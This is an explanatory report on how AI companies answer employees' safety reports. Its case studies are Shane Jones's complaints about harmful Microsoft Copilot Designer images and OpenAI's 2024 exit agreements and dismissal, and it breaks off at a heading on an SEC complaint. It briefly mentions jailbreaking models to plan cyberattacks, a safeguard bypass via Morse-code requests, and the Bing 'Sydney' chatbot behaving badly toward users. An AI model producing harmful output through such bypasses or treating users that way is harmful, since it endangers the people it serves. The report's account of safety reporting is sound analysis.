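# How AI companies respond when employees report safety risks

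## What a safety report is and how a company can answer it

An employee or contractor makes a safety report by telling someone with authority that a product, model or decision could cause harm. A model is the trained software that answers questions, writes code or draws pictures, and the people who build and test it usually see its faults before anyone else. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to recognise its dangers. If the company keeps a report to itself, the public may never learn of the problem.

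A safety report can be as routine as an engineer filing a bug or saying in a launch meeting that the test results look bad. Much of the writing on this subject, however, uses the word "whistleblower", which brings to mind documents leaked to a newspaper.

### Who reports, and what they report

Engineers find problems while building or using their own product. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model produce something dangerous, so that the company can fix the weakness before an outsider finds it. Researchers measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Contractors, who are not employees, do some of each kind of work.

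Reporting danger is part of a red-teamer's or safety researcher's job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warn that an employer can therefore argue that such a person was only doing assigned work and did not make a legally protected report. Outside testers can use the model only if the company gives them access. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, worry that a company can use its terms of service to cut off a tester who finds something inconvenient.

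A report also reaches colleagues who are trying to release a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of ethics staff at technology companies, found that companies were likely to judge people by their contribution to a shared product metric. Ethics workers then had to bring bad news to the teams trying to improve that metric.

A safety report may be about a harmful output, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, or a test that a team skipped or cut short to meet a launch date. It may also be about a broken commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are published documents that set out how each company will handle severe risks from its models. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its staff have an anonymous channel just for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other reports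 may be about dangerous users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a procedure in which staff look more closely at cases that point to serious real-world harm, and the company refers some users to the police. A reviewer may want to refer a user when a manager thinks the referral is unjustified.

A safety report can be about harm that hasn't happened yet. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. Saunders left OpenAI and became a critic of it, but the company's definition is close to his, and neither mentions a broken rule. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society.

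### A broken rule or a disputed risk

Some reports allege that someone broke a law, a regulation or a company policy. An investigator can handle these in the usual way, by establishing what happened and comparing it with the rule. Other reports claim, in effect, that a lawful decision is too dangerous. The employee and the company may agree on every test result but still disagree about what the results predict or how much danger is acceptable, and interviewing witnesses will not settle that disagreement.

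Bullock and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal evaluation shows that a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get round a model's safeguards) will make the model plan and carry out cyberattacks, which the evaluators believe could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold call the illegality of all this "at the very least highly uncertain". Without the misrepresentation, the legal case against the company would be even weaker. Since they wrote this in June 2025, California has passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA),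 which protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only above a very high threshold of harm.

Many AI safety reports are of this disputed kind because there are still few rules to break. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". The companies' voluntary safety policies only partly fill this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that the state's governor appointed, noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety protocol without violating any existing law.

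The Institute for Law & AI thought that a draft of the California report leaned toward requiring employees' safety reports to identify a broken company policy. Its *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) objected that such a limit would be highly unusual and would create perverse incentives. The objection seems right, because a company could then reduce what its employees can report by promising less.

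In practice, an employee and a manager can disagree about whether a report describes misconduct or a safety concern. Suppose a safety policy requires "adequate" testing before launch and a team tests for a week. The employee says the company broke its policy. The manager says the policy leaves adequacy to the manager's judgement, and the employee just disagrees with that judgement. At OpenAI, investigators handle misconduct, while a safety concern leads to a review of whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information.

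### Who can receive a report

The nearest receiver is the employee's manager, who knows the product but may also be responsible for the launch date. The safety team is next, and it can test the claim but may have no power over the release. Compliance and legal staff are further from the employee. They can open an inquiry, but they also work for the company. Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised this concern about OpenAI, whose reporting channels then ran through the same legal team that would have to respond on the company's behalf. The board of directors is at the top and oversees the executives. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can delay a model's release. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI listed its board among the permitted receivers and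 xAI did not.

Outside the company, the order of escalation is regulator, legislature, then press. A regulator can often demand documents and keep them confidential, though it may have no one who understands the model. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law. Journalists have none of these powers and no duty to keep the company's information secret.

People tend to move outwards along this line when the nearer receivers don't resolve the problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of first reports in its sample went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83 percent of final reports went outside. Its cases are famous ones from before the current AI companies became important, so they leave out employees whose managers quickly fixed the problem. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article recalls that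 almost all of his whistleblowing sources had first tried and failed with an official channel, but he would not have met the people who succeeded that way.

### The possible answers

A company that receives a safety report can do any of the following, and often does several in turn.

- Fix: the company changes the product, the model or the decision.
- Investigate and reject: the company examines the report, concludes that the employee is wrong about the facts or the danger, and changes nothing.
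- Redirect: the company sends the employee to another team or company instead of deciding the matter.
- Refer to internal channels: the company tells the employee to submit the report through an official route of its own, such as a compliance office or an anonymous hotline.
- Overrule: someone with authority accepts that the risk exists and goes ahead anyway.
- Restrict speech: the company uses a contract, an instruction or a legal threat to limit what the employee may tell others.
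- Dismiss: the company ends the person's employment.

AI companies can easily redirect a safety report because one company, the model supplier, often builds the model that another company, the deployer, puts into a product. Microsoft, for example, referred its engineer Shane Jones to OpenAI. A deployer may truthfully say that it cannot retrain another company's model, but it can still decide whether to keep selling the product.

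A rejected report and an overruled one look the same from outside the company, because the product ships either way. They differ in what the decision-makers believed, which usually only internal records show.

Retaliation is harming a person's job or career because they made a report. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, uses a much broader standard. Its *Recommended Practices for Anti-Retaliation Programs* (2017) defines an adverse action as anything that could dissuade a reasonable worker from raising a concern, including firing, blacklisting, isolating or mocking them, or falsely accusing them of poor performance. OpenAI also counts deliberate isolation as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion like this is necessary, because otherwise a company could not criticize anyone who had made a report. But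 it also leads to disputes, because a company that wants to get rid of someone can usually find feedback to give.

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. The stated reason can be true. An employee may really have broken a rule about handling documents, but if the company forgives everyone else who breaks it, the rule does not explain the dismissal. OSHA suggests that employers check their own discipline by asking whether the report influenced the decision in any way, whether the company has disciplined others as severely for the same conduct when they had reported nothing, and whether a manager with no part in the incident has reviewed the decision. These questions are useful to outsiders too, but most of the answers are in personnel files.

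### What the company has to protect

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An AI company's most valuable trade secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues for stronger employee protections but also explains how they could go too far. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring away one employee with access to them, and companies would have less reason to pay for research.

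A sincere and accurate report can also create a security risk if it goes to the wrong recipient. Public details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or a foreign government reproduce it.

The critics accept much of this but dispute how far secrecy extends. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies may protect trade secrets, and that staff should begin with an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which can mean anything not yet public. His example is a company whose staff openly say among themselves that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Repeating that outside the company would not help a competitor, but a broad confidentiality agreement would still forbid it.

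Employees are also sometimes mistaken. An employee may not know that another team has already added a safeguard, or may read a noisy test result as a trend. A company may reject such a report, but it should not punish the employee for making it. OSHA advises employers to protect people's rights even when they are "incorrect or unpleasant in raising a concern".

Companies also need to end arguments and release products. Among hundreds of technical staff, someone will think almost any release is premature, so a company that gave each of them a veto would release almost nothing. Transformer reports that executives fear their companies becoming unmanageable in this way, and that safety and ethics concerns come up at the leading developers almost daily. OpenAI asks employees who lose an argument to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it.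 If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is a reasonable rule for running a company, but to apply it, an employee may have to rely on the decision-makers' own account of how they made the decision.

### What the employee has to lose

Most American employees work at will. This means an employer can end the job at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for no reason, according to NCSL, the association of US state legislatures. At-will employment is the default in every state but Montana. Firing someone in retaliation for certain protected reports is illegal, but the employee generally has to bring the claim and produce evidence of the motive.

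An employee who reports a risk may also have a lot of equity to lose. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or rights to shares), which typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit whatever hasn't vested. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. At that level, an engineer who loses the job gives up roughly $250,000 or more in equity for each year left to vest. Ganz and Koch think existing case law would probably let a wrongly dismissed employee recover lost equity, though whistleblower statutes don't explicitly provide for this.

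Employees can remain dependent on the company even after their equity vests. Shares in a private company have no open market, so employees often wait for a tender offer, an organised sale whose terms the company controls. Sayidali and colleagues see this as leverage that few other industries have, and a company can use it to make people sign broad confidentiality agreements. A March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which they cite, found that such agreements can silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know that the terms are unenforceable.

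Foreign employees' right to live in the country may depend on their job. Ganz and Koch point out that an engineer who loses their job and visa may have to fight a retaliation case from another country.

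## Microsoft, 2023 to 2024: an engineer is sent to the model's supplier

In December 2023, Shane Jones told Microsoft about a danger in one of its products. He still works there, but Microsoft did not take charge of the problem at first. It sent him to OpenAI, which had built the model behind the product. Much of the record comes from Jones himself. He attached his earlier letters and an internal post to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board.

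The product was Copilot Designer, which generates images from written prompts. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024). By the time of Jones's report it ran on DALL·E 3, so OpenAI supplied the model and Microsoft deployed it. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and held a non-voting observer seat on its board.

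In October 2023, OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 3, a document describing the model's tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in it that innocent prompts sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women. This was one of the faults Jones would later complain about.

### A closed case and a deleted letter

Jones tested DALL·E 3 in what he called independent research and found a vulnerability that let him bypass some of the safeguards against harmful pictures. He reported it to his managers on December 1, and they told him to also file it in "Report It Now", Microsoft's internal system for security incidents.

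The reply came the same day, and the technology news site GeekWire later printed it. The person handling the case wrote that the team watched Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that the report did not seem to affect either. The handler added, "I would suggest you to submit feedback over Open AI website," and closed the case.

This may have been a correct use of the system, since a team that looks for intruders on a network has no particular skill in judging pictures. But Jones's managers had sent him there, and the reply did not direct him to another team at Microsoft.

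Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on December 9. He heard nothing, kept testing, and came to believe that DALL·E 3 had problems well beyond the one vulnerability. On December 14 he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He asked the board to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately, both in OpenAI's products and in the API that other companies use. He wrote that the views were his own and that the vulnerability could still be exploited that morning.

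He then told his managers about the post. According to Jones, his manager soon called back to say that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it, and that he should do so without waiting for the department's emailed explanation. Jones deleted the post. He says he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month and never received one.

### Letters to government and to Microsoft's board

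In late January 2024, fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On January 30 Jones wrote to both of Washington State's senators, one of its representatives and its attorney general. He presented the Swift pictures as an example of the abuse he had worried about, and asked for a government system where employees could report AI risks without fear of retaliation.

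The Swift pictures are weak evidence for his original report, because nobody has shown that their makers used the technique he found. Microsoft said that the pictures' origin was unclear but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

Jones met staff of the Senate's commerce committee in February. On February 14 he posted on an internal Microsoft forum for reaching senior leaders, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily and giving examples that colleagues could try. He says the post received more than 70,000 views. The prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. A prompt about teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles had produced many photorealistic pictures of armed children. He described the results for "pro choice" as insensitive or outright alarming, and Engadget's *Microsoft engineer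 who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* says they included demons eating infants.

On March 6 Jones sent two more letters. One went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The other went to the committee of Microsoft's board that deals with environmental, social and public policy matters, with a link to more than 200 pictures. He asked the committee for three things:

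- an independent investigation of the legal department's demand that he delete his letter to OpenAI's board
- an independent investigation of management's decision to keep marketing AI products without telling consumers about known risks
- an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents.

What the directors did with the letter is not public, although company law can require directors to act on a serious warning.

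In December he had reported a way to defeat the safeguards. By March his complaint had widened, and he was mostly objecting to pictures that appeared when users typed ordinary prompts and were not trying to defeat the safeguards. In their best-known denials, the companies responded only to the December report.

### Where the accounts conflict

Both companies replied to the January letter. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and confirmed that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generation products. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and had also found no bypass of its safety systems. Jones maintained that the technique worked and that he had used it to make disturbing, violent pictures.

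An outsider cannot settle this, because neither company published its tests and Jones's letters do not explain the technique. Leaving it out was sensible if it worked. Both sides could be sincere. The companies might have run their tests after a filter changed, or they might not have counted a picture as a bypass if their policies allowed it.

The March complaint has much better support. Engadget reported that the television network CNBC used the standard version of the software to recreate almost every scene that Jones described. A finding that nobody had bypassed the filters doesn't address those pictures, because a user has no need to bypass a filter that lets a harmful picture through in response to "car accident".

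Jones and Microsoft also disagree about whether he used the internal channels. Microsoft said that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones responded by releasing the "Report It Now" reply. The documents support his account. Microsoft also added to its statement that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels, since his report concerned an OpenAI product. Microsoft still repeated the point about robust channels in March, when the Associated Press asked about his new letters (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

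Jones's and OpenAI's accounts can both be true. Jones said he posted the open letter because he had received no response by December 14. OpenAI said it investigated his report but did not say it wrote back to him. Microsoft added that one of its senior product leaders had passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI. So OpenAI may have examined the report while Jones had no way of knowing. OpenAI did eventually speak to him. AIWI's case study *Shane Jones* records that he confirmed a meeting with OpenAI about his concerns.

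It is less clear how much contact Microsoft had with Jones. On January 30 the company said it was "connecting with this colleague" about any remaining concerns. Jones replied that, as of five o'clock that afternoon, nobody from Microsoft had contacted him to discuss them. By March he had met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer, as he told the board, and a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged meetings with its responsible AI staff. His remaining complaint was that the legal department still refused to communicate with him directly.

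Microsoft's statements to GeekWire did not address the deleted letter. The company may have had a good reason to demand its deletion. Security researchers commonly give a supplier time to fix a flaw before publicising it, and Jones had waited five days after contacting OpenAI. Microsoft also had commercial and legal ties to the board Jones was publicly addressing. Yet Jones says nobody gave him either reason, and the letter did not tell readers how to exploit the flaw. He told Microsoft's board that he still did not know whether the company had delivered his letter to OpenAI's directors or had only wanted to avoid bad press.

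### Which company could do what

An image generator can fail in more than one place. The supplier chooses the training data, trains the model and may add its own filters. The deployer can screen prompts before they reach the model and check images before users see them. It also decides who may use the product, what warnings they see and whether to keep offering it.

Shortly before Jones's report, Microsoft had described a similar division in the safety policies it prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. It distinguished the model from the application that people use, and said it reviewed each model again inside the finished product, where it could add and test further safeguards. For its Bing chatbot, which also used OpenAI's technology, these safeguards included content filters, standing instructions to the model and a limit on conversation length.

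Jones's requests came in several letters to different recipients. The table sorts them by who had the power to grant them.

| What Jones asked for | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Remove harmful material from the training data and probably retrain DALL·E 3 | OpenAI |
| Suspend DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's products and its interface for other companies | OpenAI |
| Repair the vulnerability he found in December | OpenAI; Microsoft could also add a filter to its own product |
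| Stop pictures of teenagers with assault rifles | Microsoft, by filtering; OpenAI, by filtering or retraining |
| Withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer | Microsoft |
| Warn users about the known faults | Microsoft |
| Change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+" | Microsoft |
| Build a system that tracks each AI report until someone resolves it | Microsoft |
| Investigate the deletion demand and the marketing decisions | Microsoft's board |
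| Educate parents and teachers about the risks | The FTC, and Microsoft through its own warnings |
| Create a public system for reporting AI risks | Legislators and government agencies |

Only the first two requests depended entirely on OpenAI. Microsoft could have added a warning or raised the age rating without OpenAI changing the model. It could also have withdrawn Copilot Designer while ChatGPT kept using DALL·E 3.

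Jones's comparison of the two products supports this. He told the Associated Press that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but that people making pictures through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because each company had put different safeguards on top of the model. He said ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems. This is one tester's observation, not a controlled comparison, but it fits OpenAI's account, in which ChatGPT refused requests that named a public figure and OpenAI filtered every picture before showing it to the user.

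If Jones was right, the harmful pictures resulted partly from Microsoft's choices, and OpenAI could truthfully report no bypass of its own systems while Copilot Designer still had a problem. Microsoft's separate denial covered its own products, but only for the techniques Jones had reported.

Only weeks earlier, in November 2023, Microsoft had used its own controls to block certain terms in its image generator after users made pictures with Disney's intellectual property, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). In his internal post, Jones wrote that Copilot Designer did a "pretty good job" of catching widespread gun violence and blood, but it let through pictures of teenagers holding guns. Someone had to decide whether the filter should catch those too, which did not require a new model.

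A risk can end up with no one responsible for it when everyone who receives a report can truthfully say that part of it is someone else's job. The "Report It Now" team handled networks and accounts, while OpenAI handled DALL·E 3 and its own products. Neither was responsible for deciding whether Microsoft should keep offering Copilot Designer to children.

Jones sent several reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He told the board that emails to the office went to five employees, that people who reported problems got no tracking number and that, as far as he knew, there was no promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this. If this is accurate, the people best placed to change the filters were not receiving the reports that should have prompted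 them to do so. Jones also alleged that the team received more than 1,000 complaints a day through product feedback, and said he had heard that it lacked the staff to investigate them all.

An outsider who found a software vulnerability had a clearer way to report it than Jones did. Microsoft's summit policies describe how its security response centre takes outside reports, works with the product team on a repair and credits the finder. A new programme also paid up to $15,000 for flaws in the AI version of Bing. Jones may not have done better with the centre, which might not have treated a disturbing picture as a security vulnerability. But the comparison supports his argument to the board that Microsoft already knew how to track a report from arrival to repair, and had not built a similar process for harmful AI output.

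### The case for sending him to OpenAI

Microsoft could not inspect or fix everything that Jones had found. If a model has learned from its training data to put undressed women in pictures of car accidents, a company using the model can block "car accident", but a user may get the same result from "traffic collision". The supplier can change what the model has learned, or at least study why it produces such images. A fix by the supplier reaches every product that uses the model, including those of companies unaware of the problem.

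Filters also block legitimate requests. Blocking "pro choice" to prevent demonic pictures stops a student from making a poster about abortion policy. The supplier might avoid that trade-off by repairing the model.

It also made sense for Jones, who found the flaw, to talk directly to OpenAI, which understood the model. He could show OpenAI exactly what he had typed and answer its questions, whereas a summary passed through several Microsoft teams might have lost the detail that made the technique work. If Microsoft's account is right, a senior product leader also shared Jones's feedback with OpenAI, so the company did not rely on him alone.

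These are good reasons to involve OpenAI, and Jones followed the instruction, but they don't justify Microsoft closing its own case. Microsoft could have sent the technical details to OpenAI, kept the report open, and had someone decide in the meantime whether Copilot Designer needed a filter, a warning or a higher age rating. Jones could then have asked someone at his own company what OpenAI had found.

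### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft changed the product within days of the March letters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported in a March 8 update that Copilot now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations could lose them access. Stuff (2024) tried the blocked prompts and got a message about Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines. Other problems remained, including violent car crash scenes.

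The timing suggests that publicity influenced Microsoft more than the internal reports did. Jones had reported the "pro choice" and assault rifle prompts to the company's senior leaders on February 14. CNBC published its story on March 6, and two days later the tool blocked both prompts. Microsoft might already have been preparing the change, but Jones had complained in February that he had reported the pictures of armed teenagers before and that nobody had fixed the problem.

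Microsoft could add the new blocks without waiting for OpenAI to retrain DALL·E 3. The blocks covered particular prompts but did not address Jones's larger requests. AIWI found that Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market, and it found no public information that the company or the FTC had acted on the requests in his March letters. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further. California's TFAIA did not yet exist, and its high threshold of harm would probably have excluded most of what he reported.

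Jones seems to have kept his job. AIWI lists him as a principal software engineering manager at Microsoft who tests AI products in his spare time. OpenAI later thanked him publicly for another finding, that DALL·E 3 would produce pictures from requests in Morse code that it would have refused in plain English. Jones said that OpenAI valued independent researchers and had listened to his feedback.

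In July 2024, Microsoft gave up the observer seat on OpenAI's board that had made Jones's open letter awkward. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft now depends less on OpenAI for models too. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes seven models that Microsoft unveiled at its 2026 developer conference, including one that generates images. When a Microsoft product runs on a Microsoft model, the company is both supplier and deployer, so an engineer who finds a fault in the training has no outside supplier to go to. Google was already in that position in February 2024, when it suspended all generation of images of people after its Gemini model produced historically false and offensive pictures. Jones cited this to Microsoft's board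 as an example of a prompt response, though Google acted under heavy public criticism.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI were supposed to make safety decisions together in one body, the joint Deployment Safety Board. Its processes date to 2021, according to Microsoft's summit policies. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their staff then documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

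Microsoft described the board as doing its work before release. Jones found the vulnerability about two months after DALL·E 3 came out, and none of his letters mentions the board as a place to report it.

Former OpenAI staff have also accused Microsoft of bypassing the board. In a *New York Times* report republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said colleagues had told him that Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

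Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

Later evidence has gone against that denial. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, it found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through Bing without the joint board's clearance, after OpenAI had advised against the test. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting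 OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Campbell did not think that this model posed a huge risk. She objected to the precedent because, once models became more powerful, the companies would need a review process that people reliably followed. However, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered a badly behaved chatbot months before a Bing chatbot calling itself Sydney declared its love to a *New York Times* columnist in February 2023.

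OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft made that decision itself, which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of Jones ten months later. It had the same control over its own product then, but Jones's report ended in a suggestion to use OpenAI's website.

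OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about when a model needed the board's review. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified in the Musk case that chief executive Sam Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo did not need one, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which each model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

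## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements and a dismissal after a memo to the board

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned them that they could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they refused. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the practice on May 17, 2024. According to Futurism, she had seen an exit agreement that contained this promise, known as a non-disparagement clause, along with nondisclosure terms. The agreement itself was secret, so people who signed it could not explain their silence.

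That spring OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had sent board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI says he leaked information. Leaked contracts and emails document the exit agreements well, but the public record of the dismissal is mostly his account and a few sentences from OpenAI.

### How the exit papers worked

Piper's second article drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under OpenAI's separation letter, departing employees would lose any vested equity if they did not sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days. The release also contained the non-disparagement clause. Employers normally offer something new, such as severance pay, in exchange for such a release, but OpenAI offered to let people keep equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take away vested equity was "egregious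 and unusual".

In two cases OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign exit agreements. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

After one former employee declined to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him in later documents that he could not take part in future tender offers, so he would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

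In the incorporation papers of the company that holds its employees' equity, OpenAI had given itself the power to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its sole discretion, and to choose who took part in a tender offer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) quotes a CNBC report that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

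OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity. The documents that Vox published contain threats to do so, but no case where it did.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI governance researcher who later described Microsoft's test in India, told chief executive Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

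Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that he and his wife had thought hard about the exit papers and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and OpenAI accepted this. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who later represented him and ten other OpenAI employees for free, wrote that Kokotajlo's refusal led to many of the later revelations and that OpenAI had restored his equity.

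An employee in Kokotajlo's position has already reported the problem without result. After resigning, the person no longer fears losing the job and can turn to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. OpenAI presented its exit agreement at this point. Equity builds up over years of service, so the threat of losing it was also largest for people who had been there long enough to know the most.

Confidentiality agreements already bound departing staff. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the AI evaluator METR, pointed out that those agreements covered anything learned inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. Someone bound by both could not reveal an unpublished safety test or call a published one inadequate.

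Barnes thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressure did more than financial penalties to keep researchers quiet. For example, a company might become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Barnes had signed the agreement herself and later sold her equity, and she could not recall ever worrying about a financial penalty when deciding what to say.

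### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited worried former employees to email him individually, according to the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*.

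In a leaked message, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI knew about it for weeks before Vox published, but did not publicly promise to fix it until afterwards.

The signatures on company documents make these apologies harder to accept. Vox found Kwon's name on a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which included clauses on taking back equity, on April 10, 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer Vox's question about how the clauses got there without his knowledge. Altman's signature shows that he approved the powers he later disowned, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause.

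Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and his declaration is one side's evidence in a dispute.

### Releasing the former staff

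Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless OpenAI had promised not to disparage them either. Piper believed this exception covered OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

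The emails that followed varied in wording. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released outright from the non-disparagement clause, but noticed that he was still not allowed to admit that the agreement existed. He asked the company's permission before mentioning it. Barnes was unsure what legal force her email had because, under the terms of her contract, only a document signed by both sides could change it.

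Kwon told senators in July that OpenAI would not enforce the clauses except in specific cases, according to NDTV. In August, a spokesperson said OpenAI had "voided" them in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). If the clauses were not void, OpenAI could later have decided to enforce them, but this probably made no practical difference to most people. About half a dozen former employees who had been in touch with Piper before the change all later told her that OpenAI had released them. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but could get a release by asking.

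OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that "we don't expect that to change". This was only a forecast, and OpenAI did not say whether everyone would be allowed to sell.

### The complaint to the SEC

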